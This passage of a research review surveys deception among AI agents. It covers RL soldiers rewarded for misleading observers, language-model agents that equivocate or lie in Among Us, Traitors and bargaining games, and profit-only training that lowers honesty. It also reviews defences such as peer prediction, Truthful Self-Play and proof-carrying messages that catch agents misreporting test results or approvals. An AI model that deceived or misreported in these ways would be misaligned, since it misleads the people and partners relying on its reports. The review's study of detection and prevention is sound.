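Messages that nobody received were thus about as informative as ordinary ones. In the first two rows, the same layers of a neural network produced both the agent's action and its message. Those layers learned to sort situations by the best action, and the messages reflected this sorting. When separate networks produced the action and the message, the effect almost disappeared. In the terms used here, the messages were closer to cues than to signals, because no agent had learned to send them for their effect on another.

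To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the *causal influence of communication*, which is how much the receiver's choice of action changes when each possible message is tried in the same situation. An older measure compares messages and responses across many games, so it can miss a response that depends on the situation. For example, if the best reply varies with the payoffs, a receiver may react to every announcement and still show no overall pattern in its replies. On the new measure, messages had practically no effect in 89.3% of the two-action games and 99.9% of the eight-action games. Each agent could already predict the other's action from the payoffs alone about as well as it could with the message.

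These measures also suggested a way to train agents. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) added biases towards positive signalling and positive listening to the learning process, which improved the agents' performance.

Neither kind of measure indicates whether a signal is honest, as the foragers' game shows. In the next table, the sender sees the correct side 90% of the time, both sides are equally likely, and the receiver follows code A except in the last row. The second column gives the mutual information between the call and the food, in bits. The third gives the mutual information between the call and the receiver's path when an experimenter chooses the call at random.

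| Sender | Signalling | Listening | Receiver finds the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, code A | 0.53 | 1 | 90% |
| Always lies, code A | 0.53 | 1 | 10% |
| Honest, code B | 0.53 | 1 | 10% |
| Lies half the time at random, code A | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Honest, code A, but the receiver always goes right | 0.53 | 0 | 50% |

A successful liar and its victim get the same two scores as a pair of honest partners, so a bias towards signalling and listening would encourage either behaviour. Adding the receiver's success rate separates the first row from the second, but not the lie in the second row from the misunderstanding in the third. The causal measure intervenes on the message, so it shows how the receiver uses it. To learn about the sender, an experimenter would have to intervene on what the sender sees and stands to gain.

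### Rewarding agents for misleading others

Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, trained agents to deceive. In their game, Rescue the General, four blue soldiers know where a general is and have to drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier has to find the general and shoot him. One green soldier collects wood and has no stake in the fight. Only the red soldier can see which team each of the others belongs to.

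The soldiers cannot send messages. They can only move and shoot, so a blue soldier has to infer the others' teams from what they do. A red soldier can mislead it by walking past the general without shooting.

Aitchison and colleagues gave the red soldier a bonus for moving others' beliefs away from the truth. For each observer, the bonus is −log *ρ*, where

*ρ* = P(action | true role) ÷ Σ P(action | role) × P(role)

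The sum covers all the roles, each weighted by how likely the observer thinks it is. By Bayes' rule, *ρ* is the factor by which the action multiplies the observer's belief in the soldier's true role. Suppose an observer gives a red soldier a 20% chance of being red. If a red soldier would fire a certain shot 60% of the time and the others would fire it 10% of the time, *ρ* is 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3. The observer's belief rises to 60%, and the soldier loses 1.10. A move that a red soldier makes 10% of the time and the others make 30% of the time lowers the belief from 20% to about 8% and earns the soldier 0.96.

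To calculate this, the red soldier needs to estimate what the observer thinks the red soldier has seen. A shot at the general reveals little if the observer doesn't know that the general is there. During training, a separate network learned to make these estimates from the other agents' actual predictions. The soldiers didn't need this network after training.

Four training runs included the bonus and four did not. By the end, blue soldiers gave each player's true role an average probability of 0.617 (95% confidence interval ±0.08) if they had trained against deceptive red soldiers and 0.707 (±0.07) otherwise. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue soldier would average 0.659 from the team sizes alone. The two intervals overlap and both include 0.659, so the runs are only weak evidence that watching a deceptive opponent is worse than not watching at all.

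Deception raised the red soldier's average score only slightly, from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where a win is worth 10 and a loss −10. The gain appeared only at the end of training. The blue team took longer to learn a winning strategy against deceptive opponents but eventually did as well as before.

Without the bonus, the red soldier didn't learn to deceive, either because deception was worth little in this game or because it was hard to discover. Blue soldiers learned to reveal their team, which they needed to do to find partners. The green soldier also behaved openly at first but became more deceptive over time without any bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that the red soldier had learned to pose as green, so the blue team became hostile to anyone who looked green. If so, the red soldier's deception made it dangerous for the green soldier to be honest, even though the green soldier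 had no conflict with the blue team.

### Lies and evasions in Among Us

Agents built on language models learn their words from human text, so they don't have to invent a code. A statement such as "I was in Storage" means the same to the sender, the receiver and a researcher, which largely removes the reversed-code problem. The researcher can check the statement against the game log to find out whether it was true.

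*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) uses a text version of the game Among Us. Most players are crewmates, who win by completing tasks or voting out every impostor. The impostors kill crewmates and win once there are as many impostors as crewmates. When a player finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors speak in turn for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. Copies of the model Llama 3.2 played 1,100 games, each with four to eight players.

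Another language model, Gemini, sorted the utterances by type. Of those it classed as deceptive, 91.2% were *equivocation*, vague or noncommittal statements that mislead but are technically true. Only 2.2% were false statements, 0.7% withheld relevant facts, and Gemini could not classify the other 6.0%.

The share of lies was low partly because the agents seldom reported anything. About 98% of all utterances were *directives*, such as a proposal to check a certain room, which are neither true nor false. Statements of fact, which a public code lets a researcher score, made up only 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said.

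The classification may also overstate equivocation. Milkowski and Weninger describe categories for falsehood, concealment, equivocation and unusable output, but none for honest statements. A crewmate who truthfully said it hadn't seen much could therefore count as equivocating. On a sample of 50 utterances, Gemini's labels matched human labels 86% of the time and ChatGPT's 64%.

Deception had no clear effect on who won. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, so players talk more and have more chances to equivocate.

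### Good liars or poor detectives

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) measured deception by its results instead of by what agents said. In its game, three of the ten agents are traitors, who know one another's roles, and the other seven are faithful. Each night the traitors remove a faithful agent. Each day everyone talks and votes to remove a suspect, whose role the game then reveals. The faithful win if they remove all the traitors, and the traitors win once they equal the faithful in number. Curvo ran ten games with each of three models released in 2024, using the same model for every agent in a game.

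| Model | Traitors that survived | Faithful agents' votes that named a traitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 10% |

At the first vote, a faithful agent chooses among eight others, three of whom are traitors, so a random vote would name a traitor 37.5% of the time. The faithful GPT-4o agents named one much less often, which suggests that the discussion misled them.

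Curvo suggests that the ability to deceive may grow faster than the ability to detect deception. These games can't show that, because the GPT-4o traitors faced only GPT-4o opponents. The same results would appear if GPT-4o deceived very well, detected deception very badly, or both. Games that mix models could separate these explanations. The traitors' prompts also told them to deceive, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would have deceived without that instruction. Curvo describes the findings as preliminary.

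### Honesty and credulity in bargaining

Bargaining gives agents a reason to mislead even when nobody instructs them to. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of language-model agents trade everyday goods such as rice and soap. The buyer's highest acceptable price is always above the seller's lowest, so a deal can benefit both. In each of up to six rounds, both send a message and an offer. If the buyer offers at least what the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint.

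In some games only one agent knew the other's limit. In one of these, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price. Each of five models played 80 games in each condition. GPT-5.2, which knew both limits, then rated the informed agent's honesty and the uninformed agent's credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as the neutral point. These are the averages for games in which the seller was the informed agent:

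| Model | Seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity | Buyer's share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 2.58 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 2.28 | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 2.25 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 2.31 | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 2.48 | 58% |

The sellers misled their buyers but got the smaller share, although in theory the informed side should get the larger one. The same happened when the roles were reversed. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed agents made extreme offers and the informed agents gave way. So an agent can be dishonest but unable to profit from it, and a receiver that scores as credulous may still bargain well.

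The honesty scale also covers more than honesty as defined here. A score of 0 means an outright lie, but 1 means a misleading but technically true statement, and 2 means the agent withheld damaging information without lying. When the average is near 1, most of the statements may therefore match what the sender believes. Only a breakdown of the scores would show how many were false.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only its own gain from the trade. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training it as a seller moved the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the algorithm, and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. With one algorithm, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading.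 When one model learned to play both roles against itself, the two sides reached fewer deals and could lose up to 14% of their combined available gain.

Training changed the agents' offers more than what they said. In an example that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce, the trained and untrained models wrote nearly identical pleasantries but offered different prices. A high asking price isn't a false report about the seller's limit, so part of the drop in the honesty score may reflect harder bargaining. The experiment still gives some evidence that rewarding profit alone makes agents less open with their partners.

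### What a public code leaves unsolved

Even when words have public meanings, researchers can't check omissions or vague statements just by comparing them with the facts. To judge an omission, a researcher has to decide what the sender should have mentioned. Public meanings can also change within a particular trade. If every seller says "this is my lowest price" when its real limit is much lower, and every buyer discounts the claim, the phrase has taken on a different meaning, as the forager's doubled reports did.

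The sender's beliefs are also hidden. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compares what agents in a strategy game announced for their next turn with what they then did. The two differed in 44% of cases when the agents had no permission to lie and 65% when they did. Most of the increase came from agents that announced one target and attacked another. This comparison needs no judge, but it shows only that an announcement didn't come true, so an agent that sincerely changed its mind between turns counts as a liar.

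For statements of fact, researchers can first check what the sender knows. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), an agent negotiates with a customer it owes something. Before the negotiation, a neutral question tests whether the agent knows what it owes. The agent then learns of a cost that gives it a reason to understate the debt, though nothing mentions lying. The researchers score only the rounds in which the agent knew what it owed. An earlier benchmark, MASK, similarly compares a model's answers under pressure with beliefs it has stated elsewhere, but in a single exchange. Both methods rule out many honest mistakes, as long as the answer to the neutral question is sincere.

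*DecepEval* (2026) changes the sender's incentives while keeping the task the same. It contains 1,532 test cases from 28 professional settings. Each case has a neutral version and a version that adds a possible cause of deception, such as pressure or a reward. This is the same kind of intervention as the forager's offer to share its meal. If an agent answers correctly in the neutral version but falsely when lying would benefit it, ignorance or an unusual code is unlikely to explain the false answer. The added inducements increased deception in nine leading models, including some that rarely deceived without them.

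Most of these studies rely on another language model to decide what counts as deceptive, and its mistakes carry over into the results. In the bargaining study, GPT-5.2 judged games it had played in, so any leniency toward its own style of wording could have affected the comparison between models. The judge could also call a seller's claim misleading because it knew the seller's limit, whereas the buyer had to decide whether to believe the claim from the conversation alone.

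## Rewards and checks that support truthful reports

A buyer that can't tell whether a seller's claim is true may still be able to change the terms of the trade. So far in this report, the receiver has taken the sender's incentives as given and estimated the sender's honesty from them or from its record. A designer can instead change the game so that a truthful report is the sender's best policy. The signal costs discussed earlier can do this, but they may also burden honest senders.

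### Promising how to use a report

Economists call the design of such rules *mechanism design*. One of its basic results, the *revelation principle*, is that for any set of rules with an equilibrium in which agents lie or stay vague, another set of rules leads to the same outcomes and makes truthful reporting an equilibrium. The new rules take each agent's truthful report and do what that agent would have done with the information under the old rules.

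In the earlier example of food along a path, where the sender wanted the receiver to stop 0.05 beyond the food, the receiver stopped at 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. Suppose the receiver now asks for the exact location but promises to use it only to choose among those three stops. A sender that sees food at 0.4 wants the receiver to stop at 0.45, and the nearest of the three stops is 0.3. The receiver will choose 0.3 if the sender honestly reports 0.4, so the sender has no reason to exaggerate.

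A receiver that hears "0.4" would rather walk to 0.4 than follow the rules, and a sender that expects this will report 0.45 instead. The revelation principle therefore assumes *commitment*, which means that whoever applies the rules will keep to them even when they would benefit from breaking them.

### Scoring one report against another

A receiver can reward correct reports if it can check every one. If it can't check any, it can use *peer prediction*, which means asking two agents about the same thing and scoring each report against the other. *Truthful Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2023) traces the method to a 2005 paper by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser.

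Suppose two scouts separately visit a valley that has food half the time. Each sees correctly 80% of the time, and each earns one point if their reports match. Honest scouts match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If one scout is honest and the other lies, they match only 32% of the time, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if both always say "food", they match every time and earn more than honest scouts do.

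The receiver can remove this advantage by also comparing each report with the other scout's report on an unrelated valley, then subtracting that match rate from the match rate for reports on the same valley. The last row of the table assumes that half the valleys are sunny and that both scouts can see which ones are.

| What both scouts do | Match on the same valley | Match on unrelated valleys | Score |
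|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "food" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Report at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Say "food" if the valley is sunny | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Two liars earn as much as two honest scouts, because they send the same reports that honest scouts would send with a reversed code. Scouts who agree to report the sunshine earn even more. The corrected score rewards any information that the scouts share about a particular valley, whether or not the receiver wants it.

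Simple matching fails in another way when food is common. If 90% of valleys have food, a scout that sees none still expects the other to say "food" about 62% of the time, so it does better to say "food" too. Miller and his co-authors avoid this by using the first scout's report to predict the second's, then paying the first scout the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the second scout's actual report. A scout that sees no food now earns −0.67 on average if it says so and −0.74 if it says "food". To make these predictions, the receiver has to know how common food is and how well the scouts see.

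### Truthful Self-Play

Ohsawa applies peer prediction to agents that learn by *self-play*, in which every agent uses a copy of the same neural network. Ordinary self-play can teach such agents to lie, as in a small game where two agents guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. Each sees the bit with probability *λ*, and they exchange messages before guessing. If both are right, each gets *c*. If only one is right, it gets 1 and the other loses 1. If both are wrong, they get nothing.

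When *c* is below 1, an agent that has seen the bit gains if a partner that hasn't seen it guesses wrong. In Ohsawa's analysis the uninformed partner acts on whatever message it hears, so the agents learn to lie every time. With *c* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.5, their combined earnings average 0.31, compared with 0.81 if both were honest. A partner that recognised the pattern could guess the opposite of each message, but the analysis doesn't allow for this.

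Ohsawa's remedy takes an amount *β* from an agent whose message disagrees with its partner's guess and gives it to the partner. The guess exposes a lie only when the partner has seen the bit for itself. Lying therefore gains 1 − *c* when the partner is uninformed and costs *β* when it isn't, so honesty pays if

*β* > (1 − *c*)(1 − *λ*) ÷ *λ*

In this example, *β* must be above 0.5. If each agent saw the bit only a tenth of the time, *β* would have to be above 4.5, because partners could rarely expose a lie.

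The full method, Truthful Self-Play, works as follows at each step of a game:

1. Every agent sends its messages and acts.
2. For each pair of agents, the training program finds the probability that the shared policy would give to the second agent's action if it knew only the first agent's message. The logarithm of this probability is the first agent's score.
3. The program subtracts the average score, so that the scores of all the agents add up to zero.
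4. It multiplies the scores by *β* and uses them as an extra reward during training.

The extra rewards cancel out, so the group's total reward doesn't change. Agents therefore can't raise their joint score by all sending the same useless message, which the scouts could do under simple matching. The extra rewards don't penalize this either, so only the task's rewards give the agents a reason to do better.

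Ohsawa claims that training then converges to the policy with the highest total reward. The theorem requires *β* to be large enough to outweigh any gain in the task from misreporting. A result it builds on requires the task to reward all agents by the same rules. Peer prediction also assumes that the agents start with the same expectations and update them using one another's reports. Copies of one network meet these conditions, but a partner trained elsewhere may not. The proof also relies on the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to change a policy to improve its reward but doesn't guarantee that a neural network will reach the best policy. The argument about incentives is therefore more convincing than the claim of convergence.

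Ohsawa tested the method on two tasks in which agents see only what is near them. In one, predators search a grid for prey, and each gets a smaller reward when more of them reach it, so each has a reason to send the others the wrong way. In the other, cars cross a junction and lose points for delays and collisions. The table shows the average loss, with standard deviations over three runs, for the same network trained both ways.

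| Task | Ordinary self-play | Truthful Self-Play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 predators | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 0.69 ± 0.14 |
| 5 predators | 2.44 ± 0.18 | 2.34 ± 0.21 |
| 5 cars | 4.35 ± 0.72 | 3.93 ± 1.46 |
| 10 cars | 17.54 ± 6.44 | 12.83 ± 2.50 |
| 20 cars | 216.31 ± 131.7 | 132.60 ± 17.91 |

Truthful Self-Play had the lower average loss in all of these comparisons and in two tasks from the video game StarCraft. But with five predators or five cars, the difference is smaller than the spread between runs. Ohsawa tried four values of *β* and reported the best, which slightly favours the new method. The paper shows how often agents sent their true internal state only for the task with three predators, so the other results are evidence of better performance but not direct evidence of honesty.

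### Signals worth following despite some lies

*Information design* is the study of what a sender should reveal to a self-interested receiver when the rewards are fixed. In the standard model, the sender commits to a *signalling scheme*, which sets the probability of each signal in each state, and tells the receiver the scheme. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) say this public commitment distinguishes the model from cheap talk.

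*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a well-known example in which a professor writes recommendation letters for students and a company decides whom to hire. One student in three is strong. The company gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from every hire. Without letters, the company hires nobody. The professor could recommend every strong student and also some of the weak ones.

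| Weak students recommended | Recommended students who are strong | Professor's average payoff | Company's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 25% | 67% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 56% | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 60% | 45% | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, four in nine recommendations are false, but the company still does better by following them than by ignoring them. A company that took every letter as truthful would be far too confident, though it would make the same decisions. If each weak hire lost it 2 instead of 1, trusting every letter would lose it 0.2 per student on average. In the last row, the company ignores the letters, so neither side gains anything.

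The *obedience constraints* state when a receiver should follow a recommendation. For each recommended action *a* and each alternative *a*′, they require

Σₛ P(*s*) × *φ*(*a* | *s*) × [*u*(*s*, *a*) − *u*(*s*, *a*′)] ≥ 0

Here *φ*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the sender recommends *a* in state *s*, and *u* is the receiver's payoff. If the professor recommends a fraction *q* of weak students, the sum for "hire" is 1/3 − 2*q*/3, so the company should follow the letters if *q* is at most 1/2. Recommending an action is enough because, by a version of the revelation principle, the sender never needs more signals than the receiver has actions.

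These constraints protect the receiver only if the sender keeps to its scheme. A professor would gain from writing a positive letter for every weak student, and a company that expected this would ignore all letters. A sender that deals with many receivers may keep to its scheme to protect its reputation, if the receivers can learn how it treated the others.

Lin and colleagues replace the commitment with training. Both agents learn by reinforcement, and the sender's updates account for how each signal changes the receiver's choices. The training also penalises the sender if the receiver would have done better by responding as if it had heard a different signal. To calculate this penalty, the designer needs access to the receiver's policy during training.

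In the letter game, senders trained without these constraints wrote letters that the company ignored. With the constraints, they learned the partly false scheme that suits the professor best. An older method, which trains the sender only for the receiver's benefit, produced honest letters. In a second game, the sender tried to steer the receiver towards one apple when the receiver wanted another. The more the receiver could see for itself, the less the sender gained.

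Lin and colleagues measure honesty as the absolute difference in the probability of signal 1 between strong and weak students. Fully honest letters score 1, and the scheme in the third row of the table scores 0.6. The score rose when the researchers increased the penalty or required the receiver to gain by a larger margin. It levelled off above a penalty weight of 3.75 or a margin of 0.15.

The measure ignores the sign because signal 1 meant a strong student in some runs and a weak one in others. A professor who always called strong students weak and weak students strong would therefore also get a perfect score. Li and colleagues extend the approach to language models that write the letters in ordinary text, whose words already have public meanings.

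### Messages that carry proof

A receiver may not need to trust the sender at all if the message comes with evidence it can check. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes *Proof-Carrying Messages* for agents built on language models. Suppose one agent asks another to refund $120 and says that a manager approved it. A digital signature shows who sent the request, but the sender is the one in doubt. It may have misreported what happened, or hidden instructions in a web page may have taken control of it. The protocol has three steps:

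1. A separate service, which the agent can't control, records the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't write to. For actions that matter, another trusted program carries them out and reports the results.
2. The agent attaches the relevant records to its message, with cryptographic proof that they come from the log, and the service signs the whole message.
3. The receiver checks the signature and the records, and labels each claim proven, unproven or failed.

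The first version covers four kinds of claim.

| Claim | What proves it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A software test passed | A trusted program ran that exact command successfully | Whether these were the tests that matter |
| A named person approved an action | Linked records of the approval, the request and the action | Whether the approval covers the present request, unless the claim includes this |
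| The agent reached a web host | A trusted observer or program recorded the connection | What the host sent back |
| The agent wrote a file | A trusted program recorded the exact content | Whether the file has changed since |

An agent's report that an action succeeded never counts as proof. Opinions, plans and predictions still depend on the agent's word. The rule for approvals requires linked records because agents name their own actions. An agent could name a harmless file-reading action "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and then present that approval as approval for a refund.

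Ghosh tested the protocol with 926 messages from real runs, of which 712 contained lies of 16 kinds. The next table compares it with other checks. Ghosh modelled the existing protocols from their specifications instead of running their software.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 712 |
| The service's signature on the message | 643 |
| One of six existing protocols | 504 to 712 |
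| Three of those protocols together | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

The receiver rejected 626 of the lies and labelled another 76 unproven. All ten that it accepted relied on old evidence. In five, the sender cited a test that had passed earlier but failed after the code changed. In the other five, the sender cited a file that it had since overwritten.

Two of Ghosh's four advance predictions failed. Ghosh predicted that the receiver would accept no lies and that it would judge at least 99% of properly supported honest claims to be proven. It judged 76 of 78 proven, because the log recorded two "page not found" replies as failures even though the agent had reached the host. The final numbers also come from a test that Ghosh had used to improve the protocol. The receiver accepted 23 of 687 lies in the first round, and Ghosh fixed three flaws before running the test again. Ghosh also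 chose the kinds of lie, so an independent test could find others.

Under the protocol, the receiver trusts the recording service instead of the agent, and anyone who controlled that service could forge every proof. The sender also chooses which records to attach, so it can mislead with a proven claim, as Mary misled John with a true answer. A receiver that needs current information can refuse evidence older than a certain age, which leaves less time for things to have changed, but they may still have changed.

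### Marks without a known author

An ant that finds a false trail can't penalize whoever laid it, so ants can't score marks the way the receiver scored the scouts. A designer can score the marks of artificial agents during training, because a training program can track which agent left each one. Agents trained by Truthful Self-Play could learn to mark honestly and then leave anonymous marks once deployed. This training wouldn't protect against deceivers from elsewhere.

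The scores would also have to exclude marks left by agents that had only followed the trail, or a false trail could score as high as a true one. The scouts avoided this problem by visiting the valley separately.

Obedience constraints are easier to apply to anonymous marks, because they depend on how signals relate to states on average and not on who sent each one. In the earlier colony with 32 deceivers, only 24% of the marks were honest. If honest marks always lead to food and false ones never do, following a random mark is worthwhile when the gain from a find is more than about 3.2 times the loss from a wasted trip. But the constraint does little to deter individual senders from lying, because each false mark makes followers trust all marks slightly less, and honest ants bear most of the loss. A designer who writes the marking rule for every agent can commit to a scheme for the whole colony,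 as long as no outsider can add marks.

Unlike a chemical trail, a mark on a digital map can carry a cryptographic proof. Ghosh's protocol would need to be adapted for this purpose, because each message names its sender and receiver. In a variant, a trusted sensor could sign a statement that there was food at a certain place and time. Any agent could check the signature without knowing which agent had carried the sensor. A deceiver couldn't create such a mark without a real reading, or move an old mark to a new place. But a deceiver could still leave a genuine mark in place after the food had gone, so readers would need to check the mark's date and look for a more recent reading from the same spot.
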